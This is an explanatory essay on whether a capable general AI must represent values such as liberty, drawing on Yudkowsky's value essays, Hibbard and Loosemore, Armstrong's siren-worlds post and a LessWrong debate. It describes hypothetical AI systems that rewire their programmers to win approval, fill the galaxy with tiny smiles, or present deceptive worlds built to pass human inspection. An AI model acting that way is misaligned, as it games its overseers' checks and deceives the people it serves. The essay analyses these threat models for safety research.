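# Whether capable general AI must represent human values such as liberty to separate good futures from bad ones

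## The question and what was believed before 2014

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have long disputed whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level general ability, would be able to tell good futures from bad ones through that ability alone. The answer matters for any plan in which a machine proposes futures, ranks them or brings them about. In a sharp exchange under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a 2014 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a commenter claimed that anyone who had solved strong AI, as some people then called AGI, would already have solved the much lesser problem of explaining liberty to it. Liberty is a good test case because a society can lack it and still look very pleasant.

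In one imagined society, people choose their own work and partners, argue over how to govern themselves, and fairly often make serious mistakes in their lives. In another, everyone is healthy, well fed and cheerful, but an authority assigns jobs and marriages and arranges schooling and news so that hardly anyone thinks of objecting. Statistics on health, income and reported contentment would favour the second society. Most human visitors would still notice, probably within a day, that something was missing there. The question is what a machine would need to notice it too.

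At a minimum it would need a representation of liberty, meaning information inside the system that tracks this feature of the world and that the system can use in its processing. But people who argue about machines and liberty tend to run together four claims, and a representation in this sense settles only part of them:

1. The system contains information about liberty.
2. The system can apply that information to cases it has not met before.
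3. The people who build the system can find the information and use it.
4. The information guides what the system chooses to do.

None of these guarantees the next. A student can memorise the definitions in a political theory textbook and still misjudge an unfamiliar constitution. Someone who is good at telling free institutions from unfree ones may be unable to state the rule they are using, so nobody else can extract it. A competent secret policeman knows which reforms would make the population freer, and uses that knowledge to prevent them.

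The question is whether a capable general AI must contain information about liberty and be able to apply it. Much of the dispute comes from confusing this with whether the AI's builders can access that information, or whether the AI's choices are guided by it. One side shows that a clever machine would know what liberty is, then concludes that the machine would be safe. The other side points out that a machine may understand a value without caring about it, then writes as though this were evidence that the machine doesn't understand it.

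The word "must" is also ambiguous. It could mean that every possible general AI has to represent liberty, a claim that a single coherent counterexample would refute, however outlandish. Or it could mean that any general AI we are likely to build will represent liberty, which is a forecast that depends on how engineers make these systems and what they train them on. An imaginary machine with unlimited computing power that has never encountered a human being is a fair objection to the universal claim but not to the forecast. A system that learned from an enormous body of human writing and handles the concept of liberty well supports the forecast, but does not show that general ability requires the concept.

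### Three senses of liberty

Philosophers disagree about what the second society lacks, and the disagreement affects what a machine would have to detect. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin distinguished two kinds of liberty. One is negative liberty, or non-interference, which a person has to the extent that others do not obstruct what he or she might do. An authority that assigns jobs and marriages plainly violates it.

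Berlin's other idea, positive liberty, is self-direction. A person is free in this sense when they, rather than outside forces, make the decisions that shape their life. Berlin distrusted the political uses of the idea because rulers can claim to know what someone's "true self" wants and coerce the actual person in its name.

Philip Pettit has developed a third account, from the republican tradition, on which freedom means that nobody dominates you. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, gives Pettit's definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. Pettit's test is whether the people affected can effectively contest the decision. On this account,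 a slave with a kind and lazy master is unfree even if the master never gives an order. Sparrow applies this to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that computers in control might, if we are lucky, keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets, and that a superintelligent machine that cared about our welfare would still have the power to stop caring.

The three senses come apart as soon as one adjusts the comfortable society a little. Suppose its authority shapes people's wishes so skilfully that it never has to forbid anything. A machine that tracked only non-interference would then class the society as free, while a machine that tracked self-direction would not. Suppose instead that the authority leaves both wishes and actions alone but keeps the unchecked power to step in whenever it likes. Now only the test of non-domination picks out the fault. So a machine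 could pass a great many tests of whether it "recognises liberty" and still miss the kind of unfreedom that worries Sparrow. (How to turn any of these senses into a formal measure is a further problem.)

### Why writers expected values to need separate specification

The common assumption on LessWrong in 2014 was that an AI would not acquire human values just by becoming generally capable, and that somebody would have to put them in. This assumption rested largely on essays written between 2007 and 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their central thesis, called the complexity of value, is that no short description of human values is enough to derive the rest of them.

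In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (November 2007), Yudkowsky made the case with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It has no mind and takes no instructions in English. In his example, you are in a wheelchair and your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You give the pump a photograph so that it can pick her out, and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes, destroying the building and throwing her body away from its centre.

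You might patch the instruction by excluding explosions, but then she could fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. You could exclude that too, but the list of exclusions has no natural end, because you specified distance when you wanted her alive. You also wanted her unburned and not traumatised by the rescue, and you would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky kept adding cases: a murderer who dies saving her, a crushed foot, the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. People have a judgment about most of these, but they don't store those judgments as a list. They make them by imagining an outcome and finding that they do not want it.

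Yudkowsky stated the conclusion in terms of program-length complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object or performs a task. A human brain is finite, so some finite program would reproduce all the judgments its owner would make, but he saw no reason to think that this program would reduce to something as short as "maximise happiness" or "maximise reproductive fitness". In his words, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." By 2012 the argument had appeared in popular introductions to AI risk. *value is complex and fragile* illustrated it with a cake recipe that has to rule out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas, because a mind that did not evolve alongside ours would lack the common sense to leave them out.

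The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so the story cannot show what an intelligent machine would fail to understand. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the head of the essay, complaining that people were citing it as proof that he had once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the essay is about how much one has to get into a machine for it to *want* the right things. The text supports this reading. Of the four claims, its argument for complexity of value supports the one about what must guide a system's choices, and it leaves open whether a general AI would represent liberty.

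In January 2009 Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future without detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth, and that even a nearly correct specification of human values could lead to such a future. In his best-known example, a mind has almost all human values but lacks the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value certain feelings as humans do, but not require that they refer to anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. He also considered the converse, a machine that makes genuine discoveries but has no consciousness with which to enjoy them, though he admitted that he did not know whether this was possible.

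Yudkowsky rejected the hope that any advanced mind would develop something like boredom on its own. Any efficient agent has to divide its effort between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. He argued that most possible agents would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best option indefinitely. He saw the human craving for novelty for its own sake as an accident of evolution. This was a claim about the vast majority of possible minds, but it was again about what they would pursue.

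Yudkowsky mentions liberty briefly in the same essay, where he lists "freely choosing" beside learning and discovering among the things a worthwhile civilisation would contain. Removing only that item would leave something close to the comfortable, controlled society. He did not say that this loss would make the future worthless. He held that there is more than one value whose loss alone would do so, but he expressly denied that this was true of every value.

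### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky wrote little about learning in his essays on wishes and fragility, but his other well-known example is about learning and comes closer to the question of whether a machine would have the right concept at all. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. In *Magical Categories*, published in August 2008, Yudkowsky worked out what he thought would follow.

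The engineers show a learning system pictures, with smiles labelled positive and everything else, such as frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The system finds a rule that fits all the labels, and the engineers make satisfying that rule the goal of the larger machine. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well and the engineers conclude that the design works. Later it becomes far more intelligent than they are and acquires technology that can rearrange matter at the molecular scale, which lets it make microscopic smiley faces. The training pictures contained nothing of the kind, so a rule that counts these faces as smiles fits the labels as well as one that doesn't. If the machine happened to learn the rule that counts them, the easiest way to satisfy it is to fill the galaxy with tiny faces.

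Yudkowsky supported this with a count. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept here is any way of sorting those images into positive and negative, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any realistic set of labelled examples fits an enormous number of them. Which one the learner settles on therefore depends on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data. He illustrated the danger with a story, which he said might not be true, about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed a test on 100 photographs that the researchers had held back, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

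The count is correct, and it shows that examples alone never force a learner to adopt the concept its teachers had in mind, but not that real learners usually pick a wrong one. How often they do is an empirical question that depends on their biases and the breadth of their training. The argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that every possible AI must learn the intended concept than against the claim that any AI we are likely to build will learn it.

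Yudkowsky's essay also makes a point that is harder to dismiss, which is that new technology creates cases the old examples could not have settled even in principle. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labeled the pictures. The same could easily happen with liberty, because few of the classic examples of tyranny involve a ruler who can predict and adjust each citizen's wishes.

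Yudkowsky also thought the proposal would fail even if the machine had a perfect concept of a smile. A machine with exactly the human concept, and with smiles as its goal, would fix people's faces into permanent smiles, because a smile is only a sign of the happiness that Hibbard cared about. Better recognition of smiles would not solve this, because the goal itself is wrong.

### The view that a dangerous machine could not be so inept

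Hibbard saw the example in a draft of a book chapter and thought it absurd. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that it contradicted itself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks can learn that difference.

Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that a computer can easily tell two images apart by checking whether their pixels match, but that sorting new images the way someone else would want is a much harder problem. This is correct, but it does not fully answer Hibbard's objection. In Hibbard's original plan, a relatively simple early machine provides the classifier that recognizes happiness, and that classifier might well sort molecular faces wrongly. The superintelligence built around it could know that people do not count such faces as smiles and still tile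 the galaxy with them, because the hard-wired classifier determines what is rewarded, whatever the superintelligence knows.

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, gave the fullest statement of the opposing view in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He attacked a family of scenarios that included the smiling faces and a superintelligence that maximises human happiness by rewiring people to be happiest while sitting quietly in jars. He observed that we would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this as the way to universal happiness, and he found it odd to call a machine that proposed the same thing superintelligent.

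Loosemore argued that such stories assume a particular design, a logical reasoner that treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A truly intelligent machine, he argued, would know that many of its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers protested that the plan with the jars conflicted with everything they intended, the machine could carry on only by believing that its reasoning was fallible while acting as though it were not. Loosemore thought no coherent intelligence could tolerate that contradiction, and he predicted that even a badly designed machine would modify itself to remove it. He also expected workable general AI to resemble the human mind, with huge numbers of weak constraints jointly settling a question and no single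 goal statement in control. He noted that about seven billion minds of this kind existed, while no system of the rigid logical kind had been made to work at human level.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a machine could simply check its plans with its makers. Yudkowsky had warned that if a machine were told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code, the easiest way to do so might be to rewire the programmers. Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to consult people before acting would rewire them before asking. They seem to have had different designs in mind. A machine built to maximise approval could get more of it by tampering with the people who give it, but a machine that must have approval before any action would break that rule if it tampered with them first.

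Loosemore makes a strong case that the machine would understand human values. To outmanoeuvre all of humanity, it would have to model human beings closely, and it is hard to see how it could do that without understanding what they mean by "happiness" or "freedom". His conclusion about behaviour needs the further premise that the machine would treat a conflict with its makers' intentions as its own *error*. A machine that correctly works out that jars produce the most of whatever it pursues has made no mistake in reasoning, and knowing that it is fallible gives it no particular reason to pursue something else.

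Alexander Kruel, a frequent critic of the LessWrong consensus, reached a similar position from the practice of software engineering. In the comments under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, he argued that a deliberately designed AI would very probably either do what its makers meant it to do or be unable to conquer the world. He reasoned that designed software fails chaotically, so an attempt to write a program that adds one and one would not accidentally produce a program that is superb at conquest. A machine's builders have to implement each of its abilities successfully, including the ability to detect and prevent errors. Builders good enough to create a machine that surpasses people at avoiding errors would, he thought, be too good to make the catastrophic error of giving it the wrong purpose. He also noted that each generation of software had been better than the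 last at doing what its users meant.

Kruel acknowledged that his argument depends heavily on general AI being "designed". He could see how it might turn out both capable and hostile if it came from an evolutionary process or from engineering that imitates the brain. He also expected that people might give a perfectly obedient machine stupid or vicious orders. Modern neural networks don't fit neatly into his distinction, because engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training objective, and an algorithm then finds the billions of numerical settings that determine how the network behaves.

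## The 2014 argument that strong AI must already grasp liberty

Kruel was commenting on a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong imagines a superintelligent machine that is secretly evil. Its makers allow it only to design future worlds and show them to people, each with a plan for bringing it about. If the people approve of a world, the plan goes ahead and works perfectly. The constraints hold, so the machine carries out every step honestly and can choose only which worlds to show.

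When people inspect a proposed world, they apply what Armstrong calls inspection criteria. These include their values and preferences, the measures they use to summarise what they see, the ways they follow up a first impression, and any tricks they devise for finding out what is really going on. A whole future universe is much more complicated than any such criteria, so a great deal can happen in it that they don't cover. This leaves the machine plenty of room to do harm. It looks for a world that passes inspection while containing as much misery as possible, which Armstrong calls a siren world.

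A siren world does not have to look pleasant at first. Armstrong thought he might fall for one that initially seemed complicated and frightening, with a hint of something worth pursuing. As he looked further, he would find confirmation of ideas about a worthwhile life that he had only half formed. He would take each doubt as further proof that the machine understood his values. Meanwhile, the suffering would continue at a level of detail that no human inspector would ever reach.

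Armstrong then drops the evil machine from the story. If siren worlds are possible at all, an exhaustive search through possible futures will come across them, whether or not anyone means harm. He had in mind "indirect normativity", a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to define what is good by what a person would conclude after an idealised process of reflection. (Christiano objected in the comments that his proposal used exhaustive search only to find formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, never to look for good worlds.)

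Siren worlds might be rare, since hiding misery takes machinery that a happy world doesn't need. Armstrong therefore added a second danger, the marketing world, which is optimised only to pass inspection and need not conceal anything terrible. He compared two superintelligences. One looks after happy, independent people and mostly leaves them alone, while the other runs a population of puppets that it can make do anything or appear to feel anything. If an outside observer scores both worlds on a scale available to both superintelligences, the puppet world is more likely to get a top score. Armstrong advised searching less hard, for instance by choosing at random among the worlds that people would find acceptable instead of taking the one that scores highest.

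### How liberty entered the discussion

In comments that LessWrong collects under *All of PhilosophyTutor's Comments + Replies*, PhilosophyTutor accepted that siren worlds could exist but found marketing worlds implausible. PhilosophyTutor argued that the things people value are connected, so someone who asked only for a low abortion rate would probably get a society that also did well in related ways. Another commenter replied that this person would get a world with no conception, or possibly no humans.

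PhilosophyTutor answered that one could ask for more specific things, such as few abortions in liberal societies where birth control and abortion are freely available. PhilosophyTutor also found it hard to see why a world with plenty of wealth, liberty, education and happiness would have nobody in it. Liberty first came up in this list. The reply was that a machine optimising for approval would give up real liberty whenever that produced a better *appearance* of liberty. On this view, we should expect discreet but total control over the inhabitants of a marketing world, because the more the machine controls people, the better it can make their world look.

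But PhilosophyTutor pointed out that control of that kind is incompatible with liberty, and that liberty is an obvious thing to specify when building an AI to search for good worlds. The other side fully agreed with the first point, called it the whole problem, and challenged PhilosophyTutor to "define liberty in code".

PhilosophyTutor replied that an AI told to optimise a car for speed and efficiency would not produce one shaped like a brick, even if its instructions left out aerodynamics. In the same way, PhilosophyTutor argued, a society optimised for education, equality and a fair distribution of wealth should do well on most other things that matter. Another commenter remarked that the car example fails if the AI starts by removing the air. PhilosophyTutor separately claimed that whoever solves strong AI will already have dealt with liberty.

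The car analogy implies that nobody has to name liberty, because it will arrive along with the other goods. If the claim about strong AI holds, people can name liberty and the machine will know what they mean, so this claim would be useful even if the analogy failed completely. Most of the dispute that followed was about the strong AI claim.

PhilosophyTutor considered codifying liberty trivial only in comparison with the problem of strong AI. It was still a very hard problem, and PhilosophyTutor did not expect anyone to solve it in the next few decades.

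### The argument from complexity

The first defence of the claim was informal. Hundreds of millions of people use the word "liberty" successfully, and doing so seems to take only a fairly small part of one brain's processing power. So it would be inconsistent to assume both that an immensely powerful AI exists and that nobody could get a computer to work with an ordinary English word.

Another commenter asked whether such a small part of a brain could really answer every question that might arise in the future, well enough to rule out any superficially attractive dystopia, with a superintelligence deliberately creating confusing cases. PhilosophyTutor said that it could, and later set out the reasoning in eight steps. They used the brain of an opponent, who went by the name hairyfigment, as the example. In plain words the steps are:

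1. Hairyfigment can read George Orwell's *1984* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels and tell that the people in Orwell's world have less liberty.
2. Doing this takes substantially less than the whole of hairyfigment's brain.
3. If programmers write efficiently, a program that does two different and significant jobs has to be more complicated than a program that does only one of them.
4. So a program that reproduces hairyfigment's ability to judge liberty can be far less complicated than one that reproduces everything hairyfigment's brain can do.
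5. Simulating a complete human brain is the same as solving strong AI.
6. A program that can do everything hairyfigment's brain can do is a simulation of a complete human brain.
7. So reproducing the ability to judge liberty is much less complicated than solving strong AI.
8. So it is unreasonable to imagine a world in which people have built a vastly superhuman AI but still have not solved the problem of judging liberty.

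Steps 4, 7 and 8 are conclusions, and the other five are premises. The condition about efficient writing in step 3 was added later, after another commenter pointed out that a program to add one and one can be far more complicated than a program that adds any two integers. The commenter conceded that this was a quibble, since the comparison does hold between the *shortest* programs for each job.

Step 1 looks like the safest premise. In Orwell's novel, a ruling party watches its citizens constantly and tortures those who dissent. The Culture is nearly the opposite. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M Banks Culture Novels* (2017) describes a society whose people pursue pleasure, exploration, scholarship or art, live for centuries and change gender at will. It tends to move troublemakers to positions where they can do the least damage rather than punish them. Almost anyone who has read both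 authors would agree that the Culture is freer.

The comparison is too easy. Orwell's citizens suffer constant interference, have little say over their own lives and live under arbitrary power, so a reader would get the right answer with any of the three senses of liberty. The example therefore doesn't show which sense the reader has grasped, or whether they could judge a society that is free in one sense but not in another. It also doesn't test the original question, which was whether part of a brain could rule out dystopias that look attractive, because nobody finds the world of *1984* attractive. The comfortable society that assigns jobs and marriages would have been a better test.

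Knowing which of two societies is freer is also not enough to judge whether either is good. *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay from the same forum, complains that life in the Culture isn't especially challenging or novel. When its people want something, they ask a Mind, one of the superintelligent machines that run the society, and they don't seem to get any smarter as they age. Someone could accept all of this and still rank the Culture far above Orwell's Britain for liberty. Step 1 of hairyfigment's argument provides the ability to make that ranking, but choosing a future also requires judging how much liberty matters compared with everything else.

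Step 5 has a less obvious weakness. Simulating a human brain is plausibly one way to solve strong AI, but step 7 compares the liberty problem with strong AI in general, which requires brain simulation to be the only way, or at least the simplest. The phrase "the same as" hides this difference. If some other design for a general AI turned out to be much simpler than a brain, we could not tell from the first six steps whether judging liberty was simpler still.

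### The argument from parts

PhilosophyTutor recast the argument after another commenter accepted that judging liberty was the less complicated problem but asked why anyone should expect people to solve it first. PhilosophyTutor replied that judging liberty is also a *subset* of the problem of strong AI, and that nobody can claim to have solved a problem without solving all of its parts. By this reasoning, anyone who has solved strong AI has also solved the problem of assessing liberty, so it makes no sense to imagine a strong AI to which we cannot explain liberty.

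Let H be the set of hairyfigment's mental abilities, and let L be the ability to tell freer societies from less free ones. If L belongs to H, then any system with every ability in H has L. This inference is valid however complicated the abilities are.

That makes it much stronger than the argument from complexity. Someone who has translated a whole book has translated its seventh chapter, even if that chapter was the hardest and they left it until last. Likewise, engineers who have finished building strong AI must have dealt with judging liberty, whether that takes a short program or a long one and whether they got to it early or late. Neither the quibble about badly written programs nor the question of what people solve first affects this version.

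The remaining question is what "strong AI" means. If it means a machine that can do everything hairyfigment can do, the conclusion follows, but only because the definition already includes the ability to judge liberty. If it means a machine whose general ability is about as great as a person's, the machine might fall short in some areas and make up for it in others, as people often do. A brilliant engineer may be unable to carry a tune, and we don't conclude that she lacks general intelligence. PhilosophyTutor needed a reason to think that general ability requires judging liberty when it doesn't require carrying a tune, and the argument from parts does not supply one. One reply raised this problem by suggesting that a simulated psychopath might count as strong AI and yet have no conception of liberty.

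The word "solved" causes a different problem. Another commenter described a way to build a powerful AI while understanding very little: upload a human brain (copy it into a computer), run it very fast with extra memory, and subject it to evolutionary pressure. If the original person could judge liberty, the copy could too, at least at first. But its makers would not have solved the problem in the sense of knowing how the judgment works or being able to write it down.

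PhilosophyTutor had a good answer. If engineers can upload a brain without understanding it, they can upload someone who knows what we mean by "liberty", ideally someone familiar with Kant, Mill and Dworkin, and ask that person without ever needing a definition. When another commenter doubted that the philosopher's understanding would survive the evolutionary pressure, PhilosophyTutor explained that only the other AI would face that pressure, while the philosopher stayed outside as a consultant.

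Letting the AI consult a philosopher answers the demand for a definition in code, because a judge who can be questioned is often as useful as a rule. The reply was that getting the AI to follow the consultant was probably doable, but specifying acceptable ways of questioning the consultant would be very hard. The reply also changed the example to uploads too crude to function as stable people but good enough as raw material for evolving an AI, which would leave no philosopher to ask. PhilosophyTutor objected that "evolution" was a stand-in for "magic" in this story. The scenario is certainly far-fetched as a forecast, but it only has to be coherent to count as an objection to the claim that strong AI without a solution to the liberty problem makes no sense.

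### Which step each reply attacks

Some of the replies in the discussion predate the eight steps. The table matches each reply to the part of the argument it threatens and shows whether it also threatens the argument from parts.

| Reply | What it attacks | Does it affect the argument from parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging two fictional worlds, which their authors made easy to examine, does not show a general ability to judge liberty. | The move from the two novels in step 1 to a general ability in step 4 | Yes. L may be narrower than the task requires. |
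| Nobody can reliably tell which computer programs will eventually halt, however meaningful they find the distinction. | The assumption, behind steps 1 and 2, that someone who draws a distinction can also apply it reliably | Yes. L may not belong to H. |
| A badly written program for a small job can be more complicated than a good program for a larger one. | Step 3, before the added condition | No |
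| People may solve a more complicated problem before a simpler one. | The move from step 7 to step 8 | No |
| Simulating the brain of a psychopath would also solve strong AI. | The use of hairyfigment's brain, in steps 5 and 6, to stand for every strong AI | Yes. Strong AI may not require L. |
| Enough computing power could produce strong AI by brute force. | The assumption, behind step 7, that strong AI is at least as complicated as a brain | Yes. Strong AI may not require L. |
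| Engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. | The word "solved" in step 8 | In part. The machine would have L, but its makers could not explain it. |
| A machine may understand liberty without having any motive to respect it. | None of the steps | No |

Hairyfigment's objection about fictional worlds applies to both versions because both start from the same ability. A part of a mind can give a machine only the competence that part already has. If hairyfigment can judge liberty in clear cases but not in a society that a superintelligence has designed to confuse people, a perfect simulation of hairyfigment will fail in that society too.

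One short comment contained both the brute-force objection and the objection about motives. The commenter argued that strong AI is much easier to achieve than an AI motivated to respect liberty, because brute force could in principle produce the first but not the second. The example was AIXItl, a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that would in theory find intelligent behaviour by searching through all programs up to a fixed length and running time. It would need an absurd amount of computing power. Someone could build such a system without putting anything about liberty into it, although it might still learn about liberty from what it observes.

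PhilosophyTutor doubted that brute force would work so easily, but suggested a way to use it. With that much computing power, one could simulate the brain of a reasonably intelligent first-year philosophy student, neuron by neuron, and tell the AI not to do anything the simulated student thinks offends against liberty. One commenter was uncomfortable with this because of the first-year philosophy students they had met. Another said that "tell", "the simulated brain thinks" and "offend" were themselves incredibly complicated concepts, and that defining them was nearly the whole problem.

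By this stage the disagreement was largely about control. The simulated student supplies a judgment about liberty, but the plan also requires an AI that follows instructions and interprets them as we intend. PhilosophyTutor openly assumed this, adding that the whole discussion would be moot if we could not program a strong AI to do one thing instead of another. They also agreed that if a strong AI came from blind evolution, its makers would have no idea how to direct it "and no reason to trust it."

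## Whether part of an ability is simpler than the whole

The argument from complexity needs step 3 of PhilosophyTutor's list, the claim that doing two significant jobs takes a more complicated program than doing one of them. A commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* pointed out that this step has to compare the shortest possible program for each job, since a needlessly long program can do a small job.

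In that form the step becomes something one can prove, but the proof gives PhilosophyTutor less than the argument needs.

### The proof

The program-length complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program for x in a chosen programming language. A program for a task must give the right output for every input. The choice of language matters little, because a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it. Changing the language therefore changes K(x) by at most the length of an interpreter, however complicated x is.

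Now let A be the task of telling which of two societies is freer, and let B be everything else that hairyfigment's brain can do. K(A,B) is the length of the shortest program that does both, with a switch at the front to choose between them. Add a short instruction that fixes the switch at A, and the result is a program for A. It may not be the shortest one, but the shortest one cannot be longer than this. So:

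K(A) ≤ K(A,B) + c

Here c is the length of the added instruction. "Set the switch to A" is the same instruction whatever the two tasks are, so c stays small even when the tasks are very hard.

The inequality allows K(A) to be almost as large as K(A,B), but PhilosophyTutor wanted the ability to judge liberty to be "much, much less complicated" than the whole brain. By the chain rule, K(A,B) equals K(A) plus the length of the extra code needed to produce B given the shortest program for A, apart from a small correction. The ability to judge liberty is therefore much simpler than the whole only if the rest of the mind would still take a lot of code once the program for judging liberty was finished.

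Part of an ability might not be simpler than the whole. A program that judges liberty has to tell a newspaper that agrees with the government from one that is afraid of it, and a woman who wants to marry from one who has learned not to object. That requires language, some grasp of motives, and a lot of knowledge about money, law and families. If A has to include most of what hairyfigment knows about the world, B has much less left to add.

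PhilosophyTutor gave a reason to take this seriously elsewhere in the discussion, comparing judgments about liberty to the problems that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called "informationally unencapsulated", where nobody can specify in advance which information will be relevant. They concluded that identifying liberty in real life was probably a very hard problem of this kind. That is hard to reconcile with step 2, according to which the same judgment takes substantially less than a whole brain. PhilosophyTutor first put the point in terms of the brain's processing power, and perhaps any single judgment does use only a small part of that. But K measures the length of a program, and a program that might need any fact has to contain all of them, or a way to work them out, even if it uses only a few at a time.

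Another commenter thought Fodor's problem was less fundamental, because self-driving vehicles and the software at the Large Hadron Collider already filter out huge amounts of irrelevant data. Those filters work in fields where engineers know fairly well what they are looking for. It is uncertain whether they would know this in the case of liberty, and the inequality does not answer that question.

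### Getting the part out

In the proof, c is small because the large program has a labelled switch, but a brain has no switch marked "liberty". To get judgments from a simulated brain, the added instruction must turn descriptions of two societies into something the brain can see or hear, ask the question, and recognise the answer in what the brain does next.

Describing every acceptable way to question an uploaded philosopher is much harder than describing one. A commenter argued that torture, seduction or a particular way of asking can make any brain give any answer, so defining a way of questioning that is informative but not coercive might be as hard as AI itself. This overstates the difficulty of describing one acceptable procedure, because "Show the text on a screen in a quiet room and wait for a yes or no" is a short instruction for someone who already has a simulator that includes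 rooms and screens. An AI would need a description of every acceptable procedure if it were free to choose how to ask and preferred a particular answer.

Part of an ability may be harder to isolate in a system that has learned from data than in a brain. Suppose that the system contains the information about liberty and that a program of only 100 bits would extract it. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs of that length, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need roughly 40 trillion years to test them all. The person running the search would also need a way to recognise success, such as a set of cases with known answers. Researchers can do far better than blind search if they have clues about how the system works, but the inequality guarantees only that a short program exists and provides no such clues.

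### Simple collections of complicated things

Some kinds of part need not be simpler than the whole. A few lines of code can print every 1,000-digit string of zeros and ones by counting in binary from 1,000 zeros to 1,000 ones. The program would not finish within the lifetime of the universe, but K does not depend on running time.

Printing just one of those strings usually takes a much longer program. There are 2^1000 strings on the list, but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits. Each program prints at most one string and stops, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that short. If you toss a coin 1,000 times and write down the results, the shortest program that prints your string will almost certainly be about as long as the string itself.

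This doesn't contradict the inequality, because part of a simple whole is simple only if a short instruction can identify it. You could run the program that prints the whole list and keep only your string, but the added instruction would need about 1,000 bits to identify that string.

A commenter on Armstrong's post used the same trick to mock people impressed by short descriptions of general intelligence. The commenter claimed they could write a program that resurrects everyone who has ever died by looping through every possible brain. The program would be short, and its output would include every dead person, along with an unimaginable number of people who never lived. But it would not bring anyone back, because no one could specify which brains to keep.

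Similarly, with yes-or-no questions, a subset of an easily recognised set can be impossible to recognise. A program can recognise the set of all strings of letters and symbols by always answering "yes". Every other set of these strings is a subset of it, including some that no program of any length can recognise.

PhilosophyTutor called judging liberty a "subset" of strong AI, meaning that it is one job among many. This differs from one set of strings being a subset of another. The argument from complexity is sound in some cases and unsound in others because people can confuse these two relations without noticing.

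### Fewer questions or finer distinctions

Suppose a program correctly answers every question on a long list, and you cross out half the questions. The program still answers all the remaining ones, so the shorter list cannot be harder. A program that adds any two whole numbers will also add any two even numbers without a single change. (This assumes that nobody will ask it the deleted questions. If it must also detect and refuse them, that could be harder than answering them.)

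But a program may have to be longer to make a finer distinction among the same inputs. A crude program might be able to tell which planets have people on them. Every planet with free people is among these, but detecting inhabitants makes no progress towards telling whether they are free. Similarly, a program that adds any two numbers, except pairs on a list of a million randomly chosen ones, does slightly less adding than an ordinary addition program but is much longer because it has to contain the list.

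How judging liberty relates to strong AI therefore depends on what the AI has to do. If it must answer any question that hairyfigment can answer, "Which of these two societies is freer?" is one of those questions, and answering it alone cannot be harder than answering them all. On this reading, PhilosophyTutor's step 3 is correct. If the AI instead has to run companies profitably, or score well on a wide range of scientific problems, its job is to sort plans by profit or by score. Separating the profitable plans that leave people free from those that don't is a finer distinction, and it could need more code than the original job without violating the inequality.

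Armstrong's thought experiment also involves two separate problems. The first is finding worlds that pass human inspection. The second, which could be much more complicated, is telling the siren worlds among them from the good ones.

### A short learning rule can produce long knowledge

So far, "the whole" has meant a finished mind. But engineers who build learning systems write a rule for learning and supply the data, and that rule can differ enormously in length from the finished mind.

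PhilosophyTutor saw no reason why liberty should be harder for an AI than other words whose use depends on context, and noted that children learn when to call a drink, a swimming pool or liquid hydrogen "cold". A rough rule for "cold" fits in one sentence: use it when something is well below the usual temperature for things of its kind. But the rule does not include the usual temperatures of drinks, pools and liquid hydrogen, which a child has to learn from experience or from other people. The example is good evidence that a learner can acquire a context-dependent word without a formal definition, but it gives no reason to think that what the learner acquires is short.

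In *Artificial Addition*, a satirical dialogue from the same forum, people who don't know what arithmetic is want to build a machine that does it. There seem to be too many facts to type in one by one. One character wants a machine that learns the relations between numbers as children do, by observing sets of apples. Another wants one that understands natural language, so it can learn from the Web that twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven. A sceptic tells them they are trying to convince themselves that they can solve a problem they don't understand.

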